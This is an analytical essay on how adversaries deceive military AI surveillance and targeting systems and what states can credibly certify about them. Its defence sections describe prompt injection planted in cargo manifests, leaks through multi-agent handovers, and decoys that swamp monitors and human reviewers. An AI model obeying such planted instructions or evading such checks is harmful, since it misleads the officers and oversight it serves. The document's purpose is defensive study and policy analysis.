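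A rule against firing without a human can be enforced with a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit. No input to the model can close the switch, but an enemy can still deceive the officer who controls it. If an enemy who wants a ferry sunk makes it look like a missile boat and the officer is convinced, he will close the switch and sink the ferry, and the state will still have kept its promise that a human would decide.

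All such limits rule out actions but can't make the system do its job. A watch system that never recommended boarding a ship would satisfy them all. An enemy can also exploit the limits. A smuggler who learns where the permitted area ends can wait just beyond it, and a false signal that leads the drone to compute a position outside the area may send it home.

### Signatures on signals and documents

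Authentication can detect forged messages. In a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the check succeeds, someone who holds the secret key signed exactly this message. The guarantee depends on the sender keeping the key secret and on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

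If ships digitally signed their AIS broadcasts, someone ashore could no longer impersonate HMS Defender. A smuggler could still report a false position, because he holds his ship's signing key and can sign whatever position he likes. An honest crew would also sign a wrong position if their receiver had picked up a false satellite signal.

A genuine satellite signal still has a valid signature if an enemy rebroadcasts it late, because the signature doesn't cover the arrival time. At the speed of light, a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

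Much of the information the navy most wants comes from the enemy and carries no signature. A radar echo, a film of a deck and an intercepted telephone call are valuable because the enemy didn't mean to supply them, or at least appears not to have. Signatures also wouldn't expose the Pentagon's planned decoy phones, because their transmissions are genuine.

The National Academies are more hopeful about authentication. They recommend that the Air Force extend "zero trust", a security approach that continually verifies the identity of every user, device and program, to all its AI systems. They think this largely addresses attacks on a deployed system, including attacks through its sensors. That is true of an intruder who inserts a false video into the link between drone and ship, but zero trust does not help with a painted deck, because the navy's own camera accurately records what is in front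 of it. In the same chapter, the Academies acknowledge that zero trust may not apply to data collected outside the system's boundary.

Strict authentication also means losing information. A rule that only signed material may enter the system would have excluded the Twitter feed that O'Brien used in Kabul. It would also exclude data from any fishing boat that is too old to carry the equipment or whose owner cannot afford it.

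### Agents that keep planted text from choosing actions

Language models read instructions and data as one sequence, so training them to ignore instructions planted in the data has mostly failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. Under a stricter design, the model can still be fooled, but the fooled part cannot decide what the system does next.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

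An officer in the strait might ask for a report on the freighter. The first model writes a plan to open the manifest, extract the cargo and weight, compare the weight with the ship's draught and send a summary to the officer. The second model reads the manifest and fills in the cargo and weight. The manifest might also contain an order to send the patrol schedule to an outside address, but the plan has no such step. If the manifest contains text meant to replace the officer's address with another, the software can trace the new address to the manifest and block the message.

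According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, while maintaining comparable performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at writing plans. Both assessments are based on tasks whose steps are largely known in advance. An intelligence analyst often doesn't know what to look up next until after reading the first document, and a plan written beforehand can't depend freely on what that document says.

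*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes how the separation can fail when several agents work together. One agent correctly treats a planted instruction as untrusted data, but then passes it to an agent that handles email. The email agent's planning model reads the instruction directly, and the agent sends private information to the attacker. The Pentagon's Agent Network, in which many agents pass work to one another, would need labels that stay with the data through every handover.

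*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes rules for such labels. Each input gets a rank from the channel it arrives on, and its wording cannot change that rank. Anything the system derives from several inputs takes the lowest rank among them. A fixed program outside the model authorises an action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough. Since there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check all the combinations and prove that no low-ranked input can change the task or trigger an action. The proof assumes that the fixed program is intact and that the operator assigns every channel the right rank.

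This proof does not cover Shkolnikov's second defence, whose effect he could only measure. The defence rewrites low-ranked text as plain statements and strips out any commands before the model answers. On test cases held back from development, it raised the share of attacks that failed from 27 to 94 per cent and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4 per cent. Adaptive attacks failed 87 per cent of the time. He tested his own design on one model, so outsiders may well find better attacks.

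Neither design protects the navy from the smuggler's best lie. Write the agent's action as

action = π(*q*, *v*),

where π is the plan, *q* is the officer's request and *v* is the value taken from the manifest. Isolation guarantees that the enemy can't change π or *q*. He still supplies *v*. If the plan is to board when the cargo is weapons and let the ship pass otherwise, writing "pump parts" is enough to choose the outcome. A planted order that makes the second model report "pump parts" has the same effect. Shkolnikov makes the same distinction when he writes that resisting injection governs whether an untrusted source can act, "not what it can say".

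In his tests, the labels did raise the share of answers that attributed a claim to its less trusted source, from 0 to 92 per cent. An officer who reads "according to the manifest, twelve crates of pump parts" knows that nobody has looked inside. The report on the Chinese ship apparently gave officials no such warning.

### When several sensors agree

The value itself can be checked against another source. Suppose radar, video and the position broadcast each misidentify a ship 5 per cent of the time, and the system goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong together with probability

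3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

The vote is about seven times as reliable as any one sensor. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks on AI to fail against several types of sensor used together, because existing attacks work on only one type at a time.

Errors can coincide even when nobody intends it. Zhang and colleagues examine an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when Uber's self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds the software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movement. The accident shows that an object which is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for the others too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a majority vote would then be wrong. No such vote failed in Tempe, because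 the software apparently relied on individual sensors and did not combine their readings.

An enemy can deliberately make the errors coincide. Suppose he rigs a small boat to return a freighter's echo and broadcast a freighter's identity. If each deception works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and the camera still errs 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 66 per cent of cases. The camera usually shows a small boat, but the other two sensors outvote it. Adding a third sensor that he can deceive would strengthen the false result.

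The navy could investigate every disagreement between the sensors instead of taking a vote. The enemy then succeeds only if all three sensors classify the boat as a freighter. That happens in 3 per cent of cases, but a coordinated deception that also disguises the boat from above produces no disagreement to investigate. The navy would also have to investigate many ordinary ships. If each sensor has a 5 per cent error rate, they disagree about 14 per cent of ordinary ships, or 28 out of 200 a day.

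Whether another sensor helps therefore depends on how hard it is for the enemy to deceive it. He can falsify a broadcast with no effort and a manifest with very little, but to deceive someone who opens a crate on the quay, he has to change what is in it.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor can check the model's inputs as well as its outputs and raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. This would be useful against a new transmitter, because the monitor wouldn't need an example of it. But the National Academies found in 2023 that AI models cannot reliably recognise data unlike what they were trained on.

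Better detectors would still have to rely on the false input looking unusual, and the manifest copied from an honest pump dealer doesn't.

The Academies also point to a possible drawback, citing figures in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after its developer added guardrails. Those guardrails changed the model itself. A separate monitor does not change the model's answers, so the example is weak evidence about the drawbacks of monitors, which are more likely to come from false alarms.

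### What a human reviewer adds

If the watch system wrongly recommends boarding 5 per cent of ships and an officer independently misses a tenth of those errors, only 0.5 per cent of ships are boarded by mistake. To be independent, the officer needs information that the system didn't have. If he reads the same false manifest and sees the same decoy on the same screen, he will probably agree with the system, and the rate will stay near 5 per cent.

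Review also catches only one kind of error if the officer sees only the ships the system recommends for boarding. He can prevent a mistaken search of a neutral tanker, but he can't catch a smuggler's freighter that the system cleared. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, people likewise checked positive detections, because there was far too much material to review it all. To catch missed smugglers, the navy must also have its officers review a random sample of cleared ships.

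Decoys use up the reviewer's time. Suppose an officer has five hours a day to review 20 recommendations. That allows 15 minutes for each, which is enough to telephone a port. If an enemy adds 80 decoys that the system flags, the officer can either spend three minutes on each recommendation or examine only one in five properly. Zhang and colleagues note that this overload could eventually force the defender to ignore the AI system.

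There is little measured evidence on how well people perform in this position. The National Academies formally found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI "has not been well understood". Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how often officers catch a false recommendation in three minutes compared with fifteen. In the case of the Chinese ship, people caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off. A certificate needs a percentage, which can't be calculated from one success without a count of the failures.

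### The defences applied to the strait

The table lists what each defence would provide for the maritime watch system and its patrol drones. Sensor fusion, monitors for unfamiliar inputs and human judgement make a correct answer more likely, but they do not guarantee one against a coordinated deception.

| Defence | Guaranteed property | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The label survives any change below the radius (with very high probability) | The total change in pixel values is small | A bold pattern exceeds the radius, and a dummy boat keeps its false label |
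| Masking against patches | The label survives any patch up to a stated size | The paint covers no more than that part of the picture | The crew paints the whole deck |
| Permitted area | The drone's measured position stays inside | The measured position is close to the true one | A false satellite signal leads the drone into foreign waters |
| Human-controlled firing switch | No weapon fires unless an officer closes the switch | Nothing can bypass the switch | A false picture persuades the officer |
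| Digital signature | The message comes from the key holder, unaltered | The key is secret | The smuggler signs his own lie, and echoes and decks have no signature |
| Isolated agent | Planted text cannot add or choose actions outside the plan | The software labels every source correctly, including at handovers | "Pump parts" leads to a wrong decision that the plan allows |
| Several sensors | None against coordinated deception; independent errors mostly cancel | Sensors err independently | Echo, broadcast and deck all tell the same false story |
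| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | None; it flags some unusual inputs | False inputs look unusual | A copied manifest looks ordinary |
| Human review | No ship is boarded without an officer's decision | The officer has time and separate information | Decoys take up the time, and cleared ships never reach the officer |

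## What can a state still certify about its own system's behaviour in war?

Every defence available to the navy leaves an enemy something to try, so its government has to be careful what it promises about the watch system. The rules for testing are a natural starting point, because the government can certify only what its tests support.

### American test rules and the enemy

Directive 3000.09, mostly cited for requiring human judgement over the use of force, also covers enemy deception. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. If a decoy leads an American weapon to hit the wrong ship, the weapon has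 failed under this definition, even if no component broke.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They must approve a weapon again if expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also have a way to monitor changes in its surroundings and input data, and must prove that they can reprogram it quickly.

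The rules have gaps. They cover only weapons, so the navy's watch system would fall outside them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, need testing but not the senior review. Some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

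The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers, is more specific about attacks on AI. Tests of whether a system survives combat must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it. Testers keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see, include examples unlike the training data, and enlarge the set over time. Although the Pentagon already uses language models widely, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to models trained by trial and error, because the test procedures for them are not mature. It would therefore provide no procedure for testing the part of the watch system that reads cargo manifests.

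The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending. A replacement could keep, strengthen or drop the wording on adaptive adversaries, so conclusions from the 2023 text may not apply to it. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI.

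The US military is under pressure to adopt AI quickly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy of January 2026 as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, set out in three memoranda. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, predicts that if AI is hurried into service to keep up with China, it will fail on the battlefield, because "the adversary always gets a vote". He wants testing to continue for as long as a system is in use, and suggests that combat units might have their own qualified testers.

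A more recent memorandum, of 28 September 2026, speeds up approvals for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. There is a good argument for this, since troops without a working defence may die while officials repeat one another's work. But if only changes to the American equipment count as material, an enemy can make an approval obsolete with a new decoy and not trigger a new review.

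### What a pass asserts

The 2012 version of the directive said that testing would "ensure" a weapon worked as expected. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the 2023 version softened this to "provide sufficient confidence". The softer requirement is easier to defend, because no test can ensure behaviour against an enemy who adapts. The directive adds that reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk.

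Written out as a certificate, a pass would read roughly like this:

> Senior officials are confident enough that this weapon will rarely attack anything its operators did not intend, given the enemy countermeasures they considered realistic when they approved it.

Operational tests take place under conditions as close as possible to those that testers expect in combat, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). But the enemy may have a countermeasure that the testers did not consider. The Academies consider it certain that models in service will also meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

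The definitions in the White House memorandum raise the same difficulty. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, which a test without an adversary can measure. "Robustness" means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, and no tester can list all of those circumstances. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A contract can stop a supplier from switching off a model, but not an enemy from deceiving it with a towed radar reflector.

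JSP 936, Britain's main policy document on military AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Related British policy describes this as meaningful human control and calls for AI systems that are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. NATO's principles likewise require clear human responsibility. If a system passes on human oversight, another state can expect a person to be involved in the decision, but that person may still see a false picture of the strait.

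### Lawful and unlawful deception

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews, which are required for every weapon, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. A favourable review therefore shows that forces can use the weapon lawfully, but not what it will attack when an enemy supplies false signals.

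Most deceptions that fool AI are lawful. The protocol expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by falsely claiming legal protection. A missile boat that broadcasts a ferry's identity to get close to a warship, and then fires while still posing as a ferry, would break the law. The protocol defines perfidy as inviting the "confidence" of an adversary, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a boat that fools only software does that.

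In the opposite deception, an enemy makes a real ferry look like a missile boat so that the navy sinks it. This fits the definition of perfidy poorly, because the false signal hides the ferry's protected status instead of claiming protection. The deception still conflicts with other rules, such as each side's duty to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

The law matters most after a wrongful strike, when other states decide whom to blame. Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so a convincing deception can excuse the officer who ordered the attack.

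### The same certificate for three different readers

Suppose the navy mounts guns on its patrol boats. The watch system can now recommend firing on a missile boat, though no gun fires until an officer closes a switch. To reassure other states, the government offers them this certificate:

> The system will recommend firing on a civilian ship in fewer than one in a million passages through the strait.

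One recipient of the certificate is the country on the opposite shore, which may become the enemy. It can't control the wind, but it does control other conditions on which the promise depends, including the signals from its coast and the decoys it puts in the water. By deceiving the sensors, it can make the navy break the promise or, if the certificate includes the condition "provided that nobody deceives the sensors", release the navy from it whenever it likes.

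An ally with a frigate in the same force wants the system to work. It can receive secret test results, attend trials and bring its own red team. It risks being hit by friendly fire, and if it uses the same model, its own systems may share the navy's weaknesses. The navy has to trust the ally to keep the results secret, even if the ally's government changes.

The third recipient is a neutral state whose tankers use the strait. It has no influence over the sensors and no access to the tests, but its crews could be killed. It mainly wants to know how the navy limits that risk, and who will explain and pay if something goes wrong.

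### How much a detailed certificate gives away

A promise of one error in a million is hard to believe without details of the testing. The neighbour will want to know which version the navy tested, on which ships, with which sensors and in what weather. Every answer makes the certificate more credible but also helps a potential enemy work out which conditions the tests did not cover.

Suppose there are 20 types of boat in the strait and the system reliably misses one of them. A smuggler doesn't know which type it is and can try only three, so he has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. The navy then publishes a list of the 15 types it has tested. If the missed type is among the other five, the smuggler can try three of those, which raises his chance to 60 per cent. The navy could reduce this problem by testing all 20 types, but it can't list every combination of hull, signal and forged document.

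This concern rests partly on a National Academies warning that an enemy can use test data to work out which manipulations will succeed. The claim that a certificate would help an enemy in the same way is an inference from that warning. RAND's toy example supports the opposite conclusion, because keeping the model's details from the attacker gave it very little protection. If an attacker can do nearly as much damage without the details, the navy loses little by publishing them.

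That argument is stronger for details of the model than for details of the tests. A list of tested boats gives a smuggler a different kind of information, which he could otherwise get only by losing cargoes. The experiment is a reason not to rely on keeping the model secret, but it doesn't measure the value of such a list, so it leaves open how much a state should reveal about its tests.

The government could give the neighbour only a digital fingerprint of the full test report and release the report after an incident. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had rewritten the report in the meantime, though not that the tests were good. Other promises reveal almost nothing. Learning that no gun fires unless an officer closes a switch doesn't help an enemy fool a camera, although it does tell him that he has to deceive the officer.

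### Who is to blame after a strike

Suppose the patrol boats sink a ferry. The government says the neighbour made the ferry look like a missile boat, and the neighbour denies it. The government might be telling the truth, or it might be covering up a badly trained model.

This problem is inferred from who holds the evidence. The navy has the sensor recordings, the software version and the officer's screen, while the neighbour has any transmitter it used. Outsiders have the wreck and perhaps some recordings from other ships. Even if there was a false signal, they would also need to know whether a competent navy should have recognised it.

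Let *d* be the share of wrongful strikes that deception really caused, and *f* the share of the remaining strikes that the state would also blame on deception. If the state always reports real deceptions, the probability that such an explanation is true is

*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

If deception is the true cause in 30 per cent of cases (*d*), a state that always blames deception is right 30 per cent of the time, so its explanation adds no information. If it blames deception whenever that is true but in only a fifth of the other cases, its explanation is right 68 per cent of the time. Outsiders know neither *d* nor how often the state gives the false excuse, so its reputation and willingness to release evidence influence whether they believe it.

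Recordings can settle part of the dispute. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing. American investigators found the discrepancy and the United States published it, though another state might have kept it secret.

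The state that holds the records often investigates its own conduct. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, mentions that the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike beside an Iranian naval base in Minab that killed an estimated 120 children at a school. Whatever the cause of such a strike, outsiders depend heavily on what the investigating state releases.

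The American directive at least makes deception a poor excuse, since it counts spoofing and decoys as causes of failure. An official who blames a decoy for a weapon's failure still has to show that the developers tested the weapon against realistic decoys. The case is less clear when an officer makes the final decision. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A deceived officer intends to fire on the object in front of him but believes it is something else, so officials could dispute whether the definition covers the ferry.

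### Provoking the breach

A rival may also want the navy to break its promise. The rival could disguise the ferry as a missile boat, film the navy sinking it, and then quote the certificate at the United Nations.

US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) publicly made a similar argument in a letter to the defence secretary objecting to a rushed revision of Directive 3000.09. He argued that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after an incident of friendly fire or civilian harm. He said this risk makes it more likely that incidents will be "deliberately triggered by foreign adversarial manipulation of hastily fielded systems" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The incentive he describes is plausible, but he gave no example of a rival having acted on it.

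Gallego was concerned with weak testing, but one can also infer that a certificate could itself add to a rival's incentive to deceive the system. Suppose a rival can stage the ferry deception for $1 million and expects it to work one time in ten. The attempt is worthwhile if the rival values the resulting scandal at more than $10 million. Without a certificate, the rival might value it at $8 million and not make the attempt. With a certificate, the navy has publicly promised that such errors almost never happen, so the scandal would also include a broken promise. The rival might then value it at $15 million, which would make the attempt worthwhile.

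A rival that does this also takes risks. Investigators could trace the signal, a crew member could talk, and killing its own citizens could cause outrage at home. A neutral state's tanker might be a safer victim. A robust system also discourages provocation, because the deception would succeed less often. At a success rate of one in 20, the rival in this example would lose money even with the $15 million scandal.

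If the certificate makes an exception for deception, a careless state can use it as an excuse that outsiders can't check. Without the exception, a rival who can cause the failure benefits from doing so. The wording can't solve both problems, but the navy can partly avoid the choice by promising things an enemy can't control, such as keeping its records.

### Why expect more than from an ordinary weapon?

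Armed forces certify ordinary weapons without promising that they will work against every countermeasure. When Russian jamming sent guided Excalibur shells off course, nobody concluded that the American tests had been fraudulent. Buyers understand that a guided shell's stated accuracy depends on its guidance signal. On this view, a certificate for an AI system should likewise state the test conditions, and readers should not treat it as a prediction of how the system will behave in war.

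Such a certificate can still expose negligence. If the navy has never tested its system against spoofed ship positions, which have been in use for years, another state can fairly call it careless. Listing a test also commits the navy to a claim that investigators can check later. Josh Wallin of CNAS warns against excessive process, arguing in Air & Space Forces Magazine that an AI system for personnel records needs different tests from a weapon. Applying this section's demands to all military software would waste a great deal of effort.

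This defence of ordinary testing is right about performance. The navy can sell or use a watch system without promising that it will catch every smuggler. The problem comes when a state uses the certificate to reassure others about whom its system will harm, because a targeted attack lets the enemy choose the victim.

Suppose 200 ships a day pass through the strait, and the system mistakes a civilian ship for a missile boat once in a million passages. That is about one error every 14 years in ordinary traffic. If one passage in 100 is a ferry, the navy can expect the system to mistake a ferry for a missile boat about once in 1,400 years. Now suppose a rival has a deception that causes this mistake one time in ten. In ten independent attempts, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and it can choose the day and the passengers. The one-in-a-million rate was correct for traffic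 in which nobody was trying to cause an error.

Jamming a shell usually makes it miss. It may still hit a house, but the enemy has limited control over which one. Enemies can also use targeted deception against forces without AI. A false satellite signal may steer a guided weapon, and a forged report can persuade a human commander to sink a ferry. AI can increase this risk by giving an enemy more kinds of input to manipulate, and a deception that works on one patrol boat is likely to work on every other boat with the same software.

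### Narrower promises

A state can promise less about the system's judgement and more about its own conduct. The table compares six kinds of promise for the strait.

| Promise | Example | What another state can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on action | No gun fires unless an officer closes a switch | The switch, if the navy allows an inspection | An enemy can deceive the officer |
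| Named class of attacker | Six specialists with full access found no failure in two weeks | The methods, if the navy shares them | A state can have more time and equipment |
| Expiry after changes | The certificate lapses with each new software version | The version number, with access to the system | The enemy can change while the software stays the same |
| Withdrawal once deceived | The navy suspends the certificate after a confirmed deception | Only the announcement | The navy may not notice or may keep quiet |
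| Preserved logs | The navy keeps all sensor data and screens for ten years | Fingerprints deposited before an incident | The navy can fail to record something |
| Incident notice | The navy informs affected states within 48 hours | Whether notice arrived after a visible incident | A hidden incident stays hidden |

The first form is the strongest during a war, because a physical limit doesn't depend on recognising the deception. The American directive has a weaker version of such a limit, which requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area to stop or request input from its operator. The limit has to survive changes in policy as well as enemy action. According to Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and did not publish the document. A Pentagon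 official said that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. Another state relying on that assurance would have had no public text showing how the doctrine had changed.

Limits set by a supplier may not last either. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy of requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. A law would be harder to change, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken up the Senate panel's defence bill by mid-November, and that the bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a compromise.

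A certificate that names the class of attacker it covers makes the limits of its evidence clear. Readers can compare the six specialists who tested the system with the enemies they expect. The certificate reassures the neighbour less than it reassures an ally, because the neighbour knows whether its own engineers belong to the named class. It also reveals which methods the specialists did not try, so a government could give the full description to its allies and a shorter one to everyone else.

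Official policy gives some support to letting certifications expire. The American directive requires a new senior review after substantial changes in the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures, and the counter-drone memorandum provides for interim and time-limited approvals. Another state can check a fixed date more easily than a "substantial" change, because the system's owner decides what counts as substantial. But a fixed date is too slow for an opponent who adapts quickly and may be using a new deception before the navy has finished testing its last repair.

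The navy must take care when withdrawing its promise, because an enemy can exploit the withdrawal. If the navy had to switch off the watch system after every confirmed deception, a smuggler could disable it by letting the navy discover one cheap decoy. The navy can instead withdraw the promise and keep using the system under closer supervision. The American test manual provides for alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or safer mode, but these measures help only after someone notices the problem. If the navy announces a withdrawal, the enemy also learns that his deception worked and that the navy has found it, so the navy will be tempted to wait.

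Logs address the dispute over blame most directly. They are useful only if they include the raw sensor data, the documents the model read, the software version and what the officer saw. A summary that reads "missile boat, high confidence" would record only the mistake. The navy could send a daily fingerprint of the logs to a neutral state, which would learn nothing about their contents but could later detect any alteration. It could not tell whether the navy had left out or falsified data before making the fingerprint. Logs also do not prevent provocation, although a rival may hesitate if it expects them to reveal its transmitter.

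Releasing the logs would show other states how good the navy's radar is. Instead, a small group of inspectors from states that both sides accept could examine the logs in confidence. Both sides would have to agree to this before an incident, because afterwards each will prefer inspectors who favour its own account.

Reporting incidents is less demanding. The White House memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers detection, analysis and recovery, and includes adversarial attacks. That is a task for American agencies and doesn't give other states a right to be told. An international promise could require the navy to report the time, place and victims within two days, and the suspected cause after an investigation. Reporting the cause later would reduce the pressure to announce a convenient explanation immediately.

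The neutral state may value a promise of compensation more than any error rate. The navy could promise to pay the families of civilians killed by mistake, whether or not an enemy had deceived it. It would then gain less by falsely claiming to have been deceived. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting liability. A rival could still provoke such payments, but the money would go to the victims' families.

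### What states have discussed

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in a United Nations group of government experts in Geneva. Under the group's 2019 guiding principles, new weapons need protection against "hacking or data spoofing". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. In September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they considered its draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

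That draft includes human judgement and control, and limits on target types and on an operation's duration and area. Of the six forms of promise, these are closest to the limits on action. They could reduce the number of people a deceived weapon harms, but they wouldn't help outsiders decide whether deception had occurred. Restricting a weapon to military targets also does little to protect a ferry that the weapon has misidentified as a military target.

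In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An enemy's false signal can't by itself make a state break that promise, although it may deceive the humans who decide. The statement includes no way to check compliance.

In September 2026, after a summit between the two countries, the United States announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Either government could use the channel to tell the other that its system had fired on a ship by mistake, if both agree to include military systems. It could also give early warning that a third party seemed to be staging an incident.

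An older agreement also covered the recipient's conduct. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's command and control networks in ways that could endanger people or equipment. In a similar agreement on AI, the navy could promise restraint in the strait and its neighbour could promise not to send false signals to the navy's sensors. They could make these promises in peacetime or during a crisis, but once they were at war, the neighbour would have a strong incentive to send false signals.
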